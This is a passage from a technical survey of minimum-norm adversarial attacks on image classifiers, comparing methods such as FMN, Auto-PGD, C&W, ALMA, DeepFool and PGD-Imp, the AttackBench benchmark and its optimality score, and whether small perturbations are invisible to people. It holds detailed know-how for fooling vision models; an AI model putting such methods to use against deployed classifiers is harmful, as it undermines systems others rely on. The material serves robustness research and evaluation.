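Some of the gain on CIFAR-10 may come from an unfavourable default step size. The baseline started at 1, whereas Pintor and colleagues had tried only step sizes of 10 or more on that dataset in $\ell_\infty$. They did try 1 on ImageNet. The loss also mattered, as the configuration that ranked first on six of the nine CIFAR-10 networks resembles the original FMN, with gradient descent and cosine decay, but replaces the margin with DLR. Mura and colleagues explain that DLR stays on a similar scale across networks, which makes the step size easier to set.

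In those six cases the tuned initial step size was between 14 and 76 grey levels, far longer than PGD-Imp's largest step of 0.158. Long steps do no harm here because the radius controls the size of the perturbation. On two other networks, the best configuration used the smallest step that the search allowed, eight levels, so including smaller steps might have produced a better result.

Tuned FMN's gain over Auto-PGD is less clear. Mura and colleagues report that tuned FMN was stronger on all but two of the nine CIFAR-10 networks, but this counts the best of three FMN configurations on each network. The first-ranked configuration alone was stronger on four, equal on one and weaker on four, and several of these differences are one or two images in 1,000. On ImageNet, the first-ranked configuration was stronger on all three networks, by 0.5 to 1.1 points. Auto-PGD ran without its usual random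 starts so that every attack began from the original image.

Tuning one configuration took 263 seconds, about as long as 35 attacks on a batch of 128 images. At that rate, tuning all 12 would take about 53 minutes, and a new network requires a new search. Tuning makes sense for a careful evaluation of one classifier, but hardly for an attack on a handful of images.

### Auto-PGD with a moving radius

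The obvious way to find a minimum norm with a fixed-budget attack is to repeat it at different budgets. Mura and colleagues did this with Auto-PGD, running a binary search between 0 and 32 grey levels for each image. On one batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images, the median norm was 0.062 after the first run and 0.054 after the fourth, and the fifth didn't lower it. These values fit a search that succeeds at 16 levels, fails at 8 and 12, succeeds at 14 and fails at 13. Tuned FMN found a median of 0.053, or about 13.5 levels, which is between the last two budgets. The two methods therefore agree to within the precision of the search, but FMN took about 5 seconds, excluding tuning, while the five Auto-PGD runs took 18 to 20 seconds.

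Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, combine the two attacks in a single run. Their $\text{APGD}_\text{min}$ keeps Auto-PGD's projected steps and momentum in $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ and changes the following:

- It sets the initial radius with a first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary, as FMN does.
- It stores the smallest successful perturbation. After a success it shrinks the radius towards that perturbation's norm, and after a failure it enlarges the radius. The rate of change decays along a cosine curve.
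- Whenever the radius changes, it multiplies the step size by $\varepsilon_{t+1}/\varepsilon_t$.
- When a checkpoint halves the step size, the attack returns to the best adversarial example found so far.

The third change is necessary because Auto-PGD sets its initial step size in proportion to the ball's radius. For a radius of eight grey levels, the first step is 16 levels. If the radius fell to two levels and the step stayed at 16, every step would move most values from one edge of the ball to the other. Rescaling reduces the step to four levels, and the checkpoints reduce it further when progress stalls. The fourth change reflects the new goal, since ordinary Auto-PGD returns to the point with the highest loss, however large its perturbation.

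In $\ell_1$, $\text{APGD}_\text{min}$ builds on a separate version of Auto-PGD that has no momentum and changes only some of the values at each step. This version projects onto the intersection of the $\ell_1$ ball and the pixel range, because clipping to the pixel range after an $\ell_1$ projection can leave part of the allowed perturbation unused.

Unlike PGD with early stopping, $\text{APGD}_\text{min}$ must compute the gradient norm for its first estimate, store the best solution and run in full on every image. In return, it uses Auto-PGD's automatic step sizes without repeating the attack for each radius. Scionis and colleagues gave it about three-fifths of the queries in their largest $\ell_\infty$ ensemble and three-quarters in $\ell_1$, which suggests that adding it to the other attacks improves the results in those norms.

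### Paying for size: penalty methods

Penalty methods turn the constraint into part of the objective. The best-known is the attack of Carlini and Wagner (C&W), which in $\ell_2$ minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + C \max\big(m(x+\delta),\, -\kappa\big).$$

The first term keeps the perturbation small, and the second pushes the image towards misclassification. An attacker who wants the smallest perturbation sets the confidence parameter $\kappa$ to zero, so the second term vanishes once the image crosses the decision boundary. A change of variables expresses each pixel value as a hyperbolic tangent scaled to lie between 0 and 1, which keeps pixel values in the valid range without clipping.

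The weight $C$ is difficult to choose. In the linear example, the objective is smallest at $\delta = -\tfrac{C}{2}(3,4)$ as long as the margin there, $10 - 12.5C$, is positive. For any $C$ below 0.8, the attack therefore settles on a correctly classified image. For $C$ of 0.8 or more, the exact minimum lies on the boundary, at norm 2. But the gradient term that moves the image towards the boundary has norm $5C$, so a larger $C$ makes plain gradient descent overshoot by more in a single step.

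No single weight $C$ suits every image. In the DDN paper, Rony and colleagues plotted the best $C$ for C&W on MNIST and found values from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, which differ by a factor of about 65,000. C&W therefore repeats the whole optimisation for a series of weights, usually nine, with up to 10,000 iterations each. On 1,000 ImageNet images in 2018, this took more than 35 hours, while 100 iterations of DDN took under ten minutes. DDN's perturbations also had a smaller mean norm, 0.38 compared with 0.47.

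*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) replaced this search with a weight that adapts during a single run. Its attack, ALMA, uses a number $h$, a variant of DLR that is negative exactly when the classifier errs. ALMA adds a penalty $P(h, \rho, \mu)$ to the perturbation's size, where $\mu$ is the current weight and $\rho$ controls how sharply the penalty bends. After each step, it sets the weight to the penalty's slope at the current $h$.

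With $\mu = \rho = 1$, the penalty has a slope of 2.1 at $h = 0.5$, where the image is still correctly classified, and 0.44 at $h = -0.5$, where it is misclassified. The weight therefore rises until the attack succeeds and then falls, which lets the size term pull the image back towards the original.

Updating the weight at every step made it change abruptly, so ALMA averages each new value with the previous weight. In a run on one handwritten digit, giving the previous weight 90% of the average reduced the final $\ell_2$ norm from 2.13 to 1.71. If no step has succeeded and $h$ has not fallen by at least 5% over ten iterations, ALMA increases $\rho$ by 20%. The learning rate stays constant until the first success and then decays to a hundredth of its initial value.

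This persistence helps on networks where the first error is hard to find. In $\ell_2$ tests on four MNIST networks with 100 iterations, ALMA had an average success rate of 99.7%, compared with 71.0% for FMN. With 1,000 iterations the rates were 100% and 96.0%.

Primal-dual attacks also update the perturbation and the weight together. They adjust the perturbation to lower the weighted sum and the weight to raise it, so the weight grows as long as the classifier is correct. PDPGD, the primal-dual proximal gradient attack of Matyasko and Chau (2021), handles the size term with a proximal step instead of a gradient step. In $\ell_1$, for example, this step moves each component of the perturbation a fixed amount towards zero and sets any component smaller than that amount to exactly zero. Scionis and colleagues use PDPGD in all four norms.

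Penalty methods need a weight, or a rule for updating one, and many iterations to balance the two terms. Their advantage over PGD is that they don't need to project onto a ball, so any differentiable measure of size can replace the norm. The ALMA experiments include a measure of visible colour difference and one based on a neural network's internal features.

The $\ell_0$ norm counts the values that have changed, so it is not differentiable. It jumps by one when a value changes at all and is otherwise flat, which makes its gradient zero wherever it exists. FMN avoids using this gradient by keeping only as many of the largest changes as the radius allows and setting the rest to zero. σ-zero (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, ICLR 2025) optimises a smooth substitute for the count. It is the main component of Scionis and colleagues' $\ell_0$ ensembles.

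### Following the boundary

Boundary methods use the geometry of the classifier more directly. DeepFool treats every class boundary as flat near the current image and estimates how far away each one is. In the untargeted case it moves towards the class

$$\hat{k} = \arg\min_{k \neq y} \frac{z_y(x_t) - z_k(x_t)}{\|\nabla_x (z_y - z_k)(x_t)\|_q},$$

where the fraction is the flat-boundary distance with class $k$ as the only rival. DeepFool steps to the estimated boundary, recomputes the estimates and repeats until the classifier errs. It has no budget, and the estimated distance sets the length of each step.

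In the example with two rival classes, DeepFool moves straight toward B, the nearer class, while attacks that follow a single gradient miss it. PGD needs only one gradient per step, whereas DeepFool needs one for every class, or about 1,000 per step on ImageNet, unless it is limited to the most likely rivals.

DeepFool also stops at the first misclassified point it finds. When the decision boundary is strongly curved, that point can be much farther from the original image than the nearest misclassified point. In the 2018 DDN experiments, DeepFool fooled the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues on 91.6% of images, with a mean perturbation $\ell_2$ norm of 4.96, while DDN fooled it on 99.6%, with a mean of 1.84.

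Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, keeps the flat estimate but continues after the classifier makes an error. At each step it projects onto the estimated boundary and limits how far the result drifts from the original image, so the search moves along the boundary towards the closest point. It overshoots slightly, typically by 5%, to help it land on the misclassified side. The Brendel and Bethge attack also follows the boundary, but it must start from an image that the classifier already gets wrong. At each iteration it solves a small optimisation problem to find the best move within a limited distance.

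These attacks don't need a penalty weight, and once near the boundary they can improve a solution in relatively few steps, but each step requires a lot of computation. In the ALMA paper's comparison, 100 iterations of FAB on ten-class datasets took 201 forward and 1,000 backward passes per image, while FMN and ALMA took 100 of each. For ImageNet, Rony and colleagues used FAB's targeted version, which picks a few candidate classes, attacks each in turn and keeps the smallest perturbation. This version took 1,810 forward and 900 backward passes, but it can miss the nearest boundary if that boundary belongs to a class it didn't pick.

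## Comparing attacks on norm, success rate and runtime

Li and colleagues compared PGD-Imp with three attacks designed to hide their changes from a human viewer, rather than with any of these minimum-norm methods. AdvDrop removes fine detail from the image, PerC-AL keeps a measure of visible colour difference low, and SSAH targets the features a network extracts from the image, under a wavelet-based constraint. They tested the attacks on four undefended ImageNet networks, using 1,000 images from a 2017 competition. They ran the rivals' published code with its default settings and timed every attack on the same machine.

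### PGD-Imp against its rivals

Each cell gives the success rate, the mean $\ell_2$ norm and the running time.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | MobileNet-V2 | WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDrop | 96.8%, 3.17, 193 s | 97.5%, 3.23, 268 s | 97.7%, 3.16, 116 s | 96.5%, 3.28, 353 s |
| PerC-AL | 98.8%, 2.05, 4,085 s | 100%, 2.12, 8,671 s | 99.8%, 2.16, 3,187 s | 97.8%, 1.91, 6,655 s |
| SSAH | 99.7%, 2.65, 428 s | 85.5%, 2.35, 948 s | 97.8%, 2.18, 265 s | 95.7%, 2.21, 738 s |
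| PGD-Imp | 100%, 0.89, 57 s | 99.9%, 0.99, 109 s | 100%, 0.92, 24 s | 100%, 0.90, 100 s |

PGD-Imp has the smallest norm and the shortest runtime on every network. No method beats its success rate except PerC-AL on VGG-19, which succeeds on one more image. PGD-Imp's $\ell_2$ norm is 34% to 42% of SSAH's and 43% to 47% of PerC-AL's, so Li and colleagues' claim that it is about a quarter to a third of the other methods' norms is true only for AdvDrop. The gap is wider in $\ell_\infty$. On ResNet-50, PGD-Imp changes no value by more than one grey level, while the average largest change is about 8 levels for SSAH, 16 for AdvDrop and 33 for PerC-AL.

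PGD-Imp's lead in norm is partly due to the choice of measure, since the competing attacks allow a larger $\ell_2$ norm if the change is harder to see. PGD-Imp also leads on the four measures of image quality that Li and colleagues report.

Most of PGD-Imp's lead in running time comes from taking fewer steps. On ResNet-50, it is 72 times as fast as PerC-AL. It averages 34 steps to PerC-AL's 1,000, which accounts for a factor of 29, and each step is about 2.5 times as fast. AdvDrop's iterations are shorter than PGD-Imp's, at 1.3 milliseconds per image compared with 1.7, but Li and colleagues list 150 iterations for AdvDrop. Other attacks might close part of the gap if they also stopped working on each image as soon as they succeeded.

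The average of 67.63 steps reported for MobileNet-V2 doesn't fit these times and is probably a misprint. Judging by how much faster the rival attacks ran on MobileNet-V2 than on ResNet-50, that many steps would have taken 68 to 88 seconds instead of 24.

For targeted attacks on ResNet-50, Li and colleagues added AdvINN-CGT, which uses an invertible neural network. All five attacks produced the chosen label on at least 99.8% of images, so only the norms separate them:

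| Attack | $\ell_2$ norm | $\ell_\infty$ norm |
|---|---|---|
| AdvDrop | 18.47 | 0.07 |
| SSAH | 6.97 | 0.03 |
| AdvINN-CGT | 2.66 | 0.03 |
| PerC-AL | 1.93 | 0.10 |
| PGD-Imp | 1.42 | 0.01 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that PGD-Imp's perturbation norm is 47% lower than AdvINN-CGT's, but it is only 26% lower than that of PerC-AL, the closer competitor. PerC-AL's targeted perturbations are smaller than its untargeted ones (1.93 compared with 2.05), which is odd because a targeted attack can never have a smaller minimum than an untargeted one on the same image. The two tests used different images, which may fully explain the difference. If it doesn't, PerC-AL's untargeted perturbations were well above the minimum, and PGD-Imp could beat them without coming close to it.

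### A minimum-norm yardstick

A minimum-norm attack on the same networks would help show how close PGD-Imp gets to the smallest perturbation. A rough substitute is the 2018 test on an undefended Inception-v3. In that test, the mean $\ell_2$ norm was 0.38 for DDN and 0.47 for C&W, both well below PGD-Imp's 0.89. However, the 2018 test used a different network, larger images (299 by 299 pixels instead of 224 by 224) and, for DDN, about three times as many gradients per image.

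DDN's norm is smaller even though its larger images should increase it. Stretching a perturbation from 224 by 224 pixels to 299 by 299 leaves the change per value the same but increases the $\ell_2$ norm by a third. The root-mean-square change per value is about 0.19 grey levels for DDN and 0.58 for PGD-Imp. The extra gradients and the different network could both contribute to this difference, and the published averages can't separate their effects. The best evidence on ResNet-50 still comes from PGD-Imp's longest runs, which reached an $\ell_2$ norm of about 0.61.

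The success rates are also less informative because all four networks in the PGD-Imp comparison were undefended. Almost any competent attack fools an undefended network on nearly every image, so most of the rates lie between 95% and 100%. A robust network would separate the attacks more clearly but would make the averages harder to interpret.

### Averaging only over successes

Because a failed attack has no successful perturbation to measure, a mean norm usually covers only the images on which the attack succeeded, which can make a weak attack look good.

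Suppose the smallest successful perturbations for four images have norms 1, 2, 3 and 4. A strong attack finds all of them, so its mean norm is 2.5. A weak attack finds perturbations of norm 1.2 and 2.4 on the first two images and fails on the other two, so its mean over successes is 1.8. The weak attack is worse on every image, but its mean is 28% smaller because it leaves out the two images that need the largest perturbations.

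Reporting the success rate beside the mean (100% for the strong attack and 50% for the weak one) reveals the problem but doesn't correct it. Averaging only over images where both attacks succeed gives 1.5 for the strong attack and 1.8 for the weak one, which ranks them correctly but ignores the harder images. Another option is to count each failure as an infinite distance and report the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on half of the images, which is 2 for the strong attack and 2.4 for the weak one.

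Li and colleagues don't state which images they averaged the norms over. If they included only successes, the bias would mostly favour the rival attacks, since PGD-Imp fails on at most one image in 1,000. The effect would be largest on VGG-19, where SSAH failed on 145 images. On every other network, each rival attack failed on at most 4.3% of images, too few to reverse a twofold or larger difference in norm.

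The bias matters more on robust networks, where weak attacks fail more often. In the MNIST tests of ALMA, for example, FMN failed on 29% of images with a limit of 100 iterations, and a mean over its successes would have excluded those images.

### Why queries are a fairer unit of cost

Running time in seconds depends on the graphics card, the batch size and the quality of the code. An iteration count does not depend on these, but one iteration can involve any amount of computation. A query is one forward or one backward pass through the attacked network, so an ordinary PGD step uses two queries.

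In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran two iterated $\ell_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10: the basic iterative method (BIM) of Kurakin and colleagues, from the Foolbox library, and PGD, from the AdvLib library. Both used almost 2,000 queries per image, yet BIM took 692 seconds and PGD 282. When they ran the attacks on one image at a time, BIM took 10.2 seconds and PGD 10.0. The earlier gap therefore came from how the code handled batches, not from the attacks themselves, probably because only AdvLib lets an attack use a separate budget for each image in a batch.

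Iteration counts are a poor measure of computation because implementations differ in how many passes they make per iteration. DeepFool used about one backward pass per forward pass in the Foolbox library, but five in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). If each iteration makes one forward pass, 100 iterations take about 200 queries (forward and backward passes combined) in Foolbox and 600 in ART. Some versions of C&W and FAB use two backward passes to compute the gradients of two logits separately, when one backward pass through the difference between the logits would be enough.

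Restarts and internal searches, such as C&W's search for a penalty weight, also add hidden computation. A limit on iterations is of little use for comparing attacks unless it covers every restart and every step of the search.

An average PGD-Imp run on ResNet-50 uses about 79 queries, from 34 steps at two queries each and about ten forward passes to test rounded images. If the other attacks use one forward and one backward pass per iteration, AdvDrop uses 300 queries, SSAH 400 and PerC-AL 2,000.

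Query counts are imperfect too, because a backward pass counts the same as a forward pass but usually takes longer, and work outside the network, such as PerC-AL's colour calculations, is left out. Runtime in seconds still matters when choosing an attack for daily use, but query counts are better for comparing algorithms because they don't depend on the machine.

### How AttackBench runs the attacks

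AttackBench is a benchmark for white-box attacks that limits each one to 2,000 queries per image. Cinà and colleagues used it to test 20 attacks in 102 implementations, counting an implementation separately for each norm. The implementations come from six public libraries and from the code that the attacks' inventors released.

Cinà and colleagues tested the attacks on nine networks. For CIFAR-10, they used one undefended network and four with different defences, and ran the attacks on the dataset's whole test set. For ImageNet, they used an undefended ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained networks, with 5,000 images. They report 815 experiments, but the ones they itemise add up to 650: 510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet, where they left out some implementations that had performed badly on CIFAR-10.

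Without changing an attack's code, the benchmark wraps the network in a layer that counts every forward and backward pass for each image. After 2,000 queries on an image, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running without crashing but can no longer make progress.

The wrapper also stores the smallest successful perturbation from each run, because some attacks return their last image, which may not be their best. In the linear example from the beginning, PGD first fooled the classifier at an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 1.5 and then continued to 3, but AttackBench would record 1.5. It therefore gives every attack the smaller norm that PGD-Imp gets from stopping early, though not the saving in computation.

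A fixed-budget attack needs a search over budgets, because its result depends on the budget. AttackBench runs such an attack ten times per image, with about 100 steps each time. The first budget in $\ell_\infty$ is one grey level. AttackBench doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one budget that fails and one that works. It then uses the remaining runs to narrow the gap between them by bisection.

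For example, suppose an attack can succeed on an image with any budget of at least 5.3 grey levels. The search first tries 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels, and the attack succeeds only at 8. The search then tries 6, 5, 5.5, 5.25, 5.375 and 5.3125, and the attack succeeds at the last of these. The final budget is within 0.02 levels of the true threshold, provided 100 steps are enough for the attack to succeed at each budget above the threshold.

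### The optimality score

Comparing success rates at only one budget can miss large differences between attacks. For example, if the smallest known successful perturbations for four images have norms 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an attack finds perturbations with norms 1, 2, 4 and 6, both sets fool half of the images at a budget of 2. At a budget of 3, the attack still fools only half, while the smallest known perturbations fool three quarters.

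AttackBench instead compares whole robustness curves. For each image, it takes the smallest distance that any attack in the benchmark has found. These distances define the curve of an imaginary best attack. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the smallest budget at which that curve reaches zero. For any attack with robustness curve $R(\varepsilon)$, let $A$ be the area under the curve up to $\varepsilon_0$, and let $A^\star$ be the same area for the best attack. The score, called local optimality, is

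$$\text{optimality} = \frac{R(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{R(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A^\star}, \qquad A = \int_0^{\varepsilon_0} R(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon.$$

Here $R(0)$ is the accuracy on unaltered images. Cinà and colleagues print $R(\varepsilon_0)$ instead, which would be zero for the best attack, but their explanation makes it clear that they mean $R(0)$, and Scionis and colleagues write the formula that way. An attack scores 1 if it matches the best distance on every image and 0 if it never fools the model within $\varepsilon_0$.

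In the example, suppose that the classifier labels all four unaltered images correctly, so that $R(0) = 1$. The best curve reaches zero at $\varepsilon_0 = 4$. The area under a robustness curve equals the average distance, with every distance above $\varepsilon_0$ cut down to $\varepsilon_0$. For the best attack, that is $(1+2+3+4)/4 = 2.5$. For the attack under test, the 6 becomes a 4, so the area is $(1+2+4+4)/4 = 2.75$. The score is

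$$\frac{4 - 2.75}{4 - 2.5} = \frac{1.25}{1.5} \approx 0.83.$$

In the earlier discussion of averages, the weak attack found perturbations of norm 1.2 and 2.4 and then failed twice. It scores 0.73, and the strong attack scores 1. This ranking is correct because the score counts each failure as $\varepsilon_0$ instead of excluding it.

Writing the score as a sum over the images that the classifier first gets right exposes some of its quirks. If $r_i$ is the distance the attack found on image $i$ and $r_i^\star$ is the best known distance, then

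$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\sum_i \big(\varepsilon_0 - \min(r_i, \varepsilon_0)\big)}{\sum_i \big(\varepsilon_0 - r_i^\star\big)}.$$

The hardest image contributes nothing to either sum. In the example, the attack would score 0.83 whether it fooled the fourth image at 4, at 6, or not at all. Easy images contribute most, because they lie farthest below $\varepsilon_0$.

The hardest image does determine $\varepsilon_0$, though, and so affects every score. Suppose its best distance were 12 instead of 4, and the attack found 14. The score would rise from 0.83 to $29/30$, or about 0.97, even with the same results on the other three images. On a network where a few images are very hard to attack, all scores move towards 1, so a difference of two points near the top of a ranking can correspond to a sizeable difference in perturbation size.

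The score also depends on which other attacks are in the benchmark. If a new attack fooled the second image at 0.5 instead of 2, the score of the attack in the example would drop from 0.83 to 0.67. A score of 1 means only that no other attack in the benchmark did better, and the true minimum may be smaller. Cinà and colleagues reduce this risk by including more than a hundred implementations, whereas a typical paper compares its attack with a handful of others.

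### Which attacks come closest

Cinà and colleagues average each attack's score over the networks for a dataset and call the result global optimality. The table gives this figure, in percent, for the three highest-ranked attacks for each norm. Auto-PGD-T runs Auto-PGD against several target classes and keeps the best result.

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | σ-zero 98.4, FMN 85.3, VFGA 80.2 | σ-zero 99.8, FMN 87.5, VFGA 71.2 |
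| $\ell_1$ | PDPGD 93.2, Auto-PGD 90.9, FMN 90.4 | Auto-PGD 98.0, PDPGD 97.3, Auto-PGD-T 94.8 |
| $\ell_2$ | DDN 92.9, Auto-PGD 92.9, Auto-PGD-T 92.2 | DDN 98.6, Auto-PGD-T 98.1, BIM 97.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Auto-PGD-T 97.6, Auto-PGD 97.5, BIM 94.6 | Auto-PGD-T 99.2, PDPGD 98.2, FMN 98.2 |

Most surprisingly, fixed-budget attacks do well at finding minimum-norm perturbations, a task they weren't designed for. Auto-PGD leads in $\ell_\infty$ on both datasets and ties with DDN in $\ell_2$ on CIFAR-10. Even BIM, one of the oldest iterated attacks, comes within three points of the leader in $\ell_\infty$ on CIFAR-10 and within about one point on ImageNet, where it scores 98.0. Searching over budgets and keeping the smallest one that succeeds seems to close most of the gap between PGD and a true minimum-norm attack, although it requires running the attack ten times.

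None of the top-ranked attacks uses a fixed step size, and Cinà and colleagues take this to confirm that reducing the step during a run gives better results. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the attacks also differ in their losses, projections and targets. Cinà and colleagues also observe that nearly all of the leading attacks normalise the gradient or use only its sign, so the gradient's magnitude doesn't determine how far the image moves.

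High success rates don't guarantee small perturbations. Foolbox's version of DeepFool, which stops at the first misclassification, fooled the CIFAR-10 networks on more than 98% of images, but its optimality was 40.6% in $\ell_2$ and 46.8% in $\ell_\infty$. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step at each of ten budgets, scored higher in $\ell_\infty$, at 62.9%, using about 60 queries per image. PGD-Imp also stops at the first misclassification but takes far shorter steps than DeepFool, so DeepFool's score is a poor guide to how PGD-Imp would perform.

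Success rates are still useful for detecting faults. With no limit on the perturbation, a working attack should eventually fool the classifier on every image. Foolbox's version of the Brendel and Bethge attack succeeded on only 38% to 43% of CIFAR-10 images, so there was probably a fault in the attack, its starting point or the way the benchmark ran it.

Early stopping can lower an attack's success rate on harder tasks. The $\ell_0$ attack VFGA used an average of 406 queries on CIFAR-10, compared with nearly 2,000 for σ-zero, but its success rate fell from 94.4% on CIFAR-10 to 63.6% on ImageNet.

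For the $\ell_0$ attacks on CIFAR-10, the running times in these rankings match those on the slowest of the five networks, whereas the query counts are averages over all five. The times can still show which attack is slower on that network, but dividing them by the query counts would give the wrong time per query.

The rankings also use each attack's default settings, and Mura and colleagues showed for FMN that tuning can improve on these. In the CIFAR-10 ranking for $\ell_2$, only 2.1 points separate the first attack from the fifth, so modest tuning might reorder them.

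### When the code matters more than the attack

Two implementations of the same attack can differ more than two different attacks. In $\ell_1$ on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scores 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in ART. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to one default setting: ART starts the attack from five random points at every budget, where the original uses one. The extra starts use up queries, so the attack reaches its query limit before the search gets to small budgets. Without that limit, the extra starts would make the attack slower and possibly stronger.

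On ImageNet, the original implementation scores 36.2% in $\ell_2$ and 39.1% in $\ell_\infty$, while AdvLib's scores 95.9% and 97.0%. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original uses cross-entropy by default, while AdvLib uses the difference of logits ratio. The loss may not fully explain the gap, because the two implementations give similar results on CIFAR-10 despite using these different losses by default. The ranking table lists the two as similar in $\ell_2$ on ImageNet, which contradicts the 36.2% score.

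Cinà and colleagues report finding five programming errors and describe three:

- The original code for the Brendel and Bethge attack crashes unless every image in the batch is misclassified at the start.
- DeepFool in the Torchattacks library fails if a label in the batch equals the number of classes.
- FMN in Foolbox can crash in $\ell_0$ during its projection step.

A poor default is harder to notice than a crash because it still produces plausible numbers, and someone evaluating a defence could mistake the attack's failure for the defence's robustness. Cinà, Rony and Pintor warn on the project's website that faulty evaluations may have inflated published results.

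The benchmark has continued since the original paper. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor et al., 2025) describes an online leaderboard that updates as new attacks arrive, and still lists σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and Auto-PGD as the consistent leaders. The benchmark stores every attack's distance for each image, so it can recompute the scores without rerunning old attacks. *AttackBenchLib* (Trebiani, Cinà et al.) rebuilds the framework as a Python library. The library adds a newer version of DeepFool but doesn't include σ-zero.

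PGD-Imp is not on that list either, nor is it among the 20 attacks in the original paper. The benchmark already includes an undefended ResNet-50, so adding PGD-Imp would answer the question its own comparison leaves open. With standard settings, PGD-Imp would use only about 4% of the allowed queries. A fairer test would raise $T$ to about 2,500, which would use most of the 2,000 queries on an average image. Its mean $\ell_2$ norm would then probably fall between 0.89 and 0.61, the value from its longest runs.

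### Combining attacks

Ranking attacks one at a time can be misleading for anyone who plans to run several. Suppose again that the best known distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and compare three attacks:

| Attack | Distances found | Optimality alone | Optimality combined with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 0.83 | – |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| C | 1, 2, 3.9, 5 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

C has the best score, but adding it to A gains almost nothing because both do well on the same images. Adding B to A helps most, even though B is the weakest alone, because B finds the smallest perturbation on the two images where A doesn't.

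Scionis and colleagues raise this objection to AttackBench's ranking. They also object to giving every attack the same number of queries, since some improve little after the first 100 or 200. Their method starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack would raise the average optimality most per added query, until the total runs out. It may not find the best combination, but checking every combination would take too long.

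They compared the resulting ensembles with AutoAttack on 13 defended networks that they had not used to choose the attacks. In $\ell_2$, an ensemble with 4,000 queries per image matched or exceeded AutoAttack's optimality on 12 of the networks, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries. In $\ell_1$, the ensemble did so on eight networks with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000. In $\ell_\infty$, the ensemble did so on at most ten.

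The comparison somewhat favours the ensembles, because Scionis and colleagues chose them to maximise optimality, whereas AutoAttack searches for any error within a single budget and is not designed to make its perturbations smaller.

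## Whether a small norm makes a change invisible

Many attackers care about the size of a perturbation mainly as a proxy for whether a person would notice it. Earlier "imperceptible" attacks added a loss term or module based on human vision. Li and colleagues argue that these additions are unnecessary because an attack that crosses the decision boundary with a minimal perturbation is already imperceptible.

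The smallest perturbation that fools a classifier can still be visible, because its size depends on the classifier. A change of one grey level is plausibly invisible, but if a network resists changes of up to eight levels, even a perfect minimum-norm attack may leave visible marks.

### How well norms track human sight

*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) shows that people can overlook a change with a large norm, such as a slight shift or rotation of a photograph. In two examples of 32 by 32 pixels, such a change altered at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values and had an $\ell_2$ norm of at least 15.8, but the pictures still looked alike.

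The other assumption is that people overlook any change with a small norm. To test it, Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people to choose one of ten labels for each of 25 images. One group saw unaltered images, another saw ordinary adversarial examples, and a third saw images with perturbations of about the same norm, designed to mislead people as well as the network. The table gives the average share of correct labels.

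| Size of the change | Unaltered | Ordinary attack | Designed to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$: 4% to 5% of pixels (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| $\ell_2$: 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| $\ell_\infty$: 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A norm limit of this size doesn't guarantee that an image looks the same. But these limits are much larger than PGD-Imp's perturbations. An $\ell_2$ norm of 6 on a CIFAR-10 image is a root-mean-square change of about 28 grey levels per value, nearly 50 times PGD-Imp's 0.58 on ResNet-50. Sharif and colleagues accept that a lower limit might be sufficient, but warn that attacks might then fail. This concerned them because they attacked the robust networks of Mądry and colleagues.

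In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) had participants press a key to strengthen a change to a photograph until they could just see it. Participants could step back to the original at any time. The analysis covers the 42 of 68 participants who passed all the attention checks.

Two of the changes to a photograph of a cat each altered 288 red values by equal amounts. The median participant noticed the change at 37 grey levels when the altered values were around the cat's eyes, but only at 62 when they were scattered at random. No pixel norm can account for this difference, because at equal strength the two changes had the same norm for every $p$.

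Visibility also depends on the pattern of the change. On a photograph of a macaw, the median participant noticed PGD's noise at an $\ell_2$ norm of about 4.1, but didn't notice a change that moved every value towards mid-grey by the same amount until the norm reached about 17.3.

Norms are therefore a poor way to rank different kinds of change by visibility, but a small enough norm could still guarantee that a change is invisible. The macaw result gives a rough idea of how small. The median participant noticed the PGD noise at a root-mean-square change of about two grey levels per value, which is 3.5 times PGD-Imp's average. That margin is comfortable, but it comes from one photograph, and about half of the participants noticed smaller changes.

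### Hiding a larger change

People notice some changes more easily than others, so an attack can make a larger change if it puts it where it shows least. PerC-AL, from *Towards Large Yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations With Perceptual Color Distance* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020), does this with colour. It alternates between the classification loss and the colour difference as it updates the perturbation. It measures colour difference with CIEDE2000, a formula for how different two colours look. According to Rony and colleagues, a difference below 1 is generally invisible, one between 1 and 2 shows on close inspection, and one between 2 and 10 shows at a glance.

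Zhao and colleagues also built a version of C&W that uses the colour formula. With the longest search, its perturbations had a larger $\ell_2$ norm than those of ordinary C&W (0.56 compared with 0.41) but a smaller total colour difference (33 compared with 54). If the formula is right, the perturbations with the larger norm should therefore be harder to see.

AdvDrop and SSAH work with frequencies instead. AdvDrop uses the discrete cosine transform, as JPEG does, to identify the detail it discards. SSAH uses a wavelet transform to separate coarse shapes from fine detail, so it can treat them differently.

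Other attacks set no limit on the pixel norm and alter colours or textures in ways meant to look natural. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports claims that these changes generally withstand JPEG compression and adversarial training.

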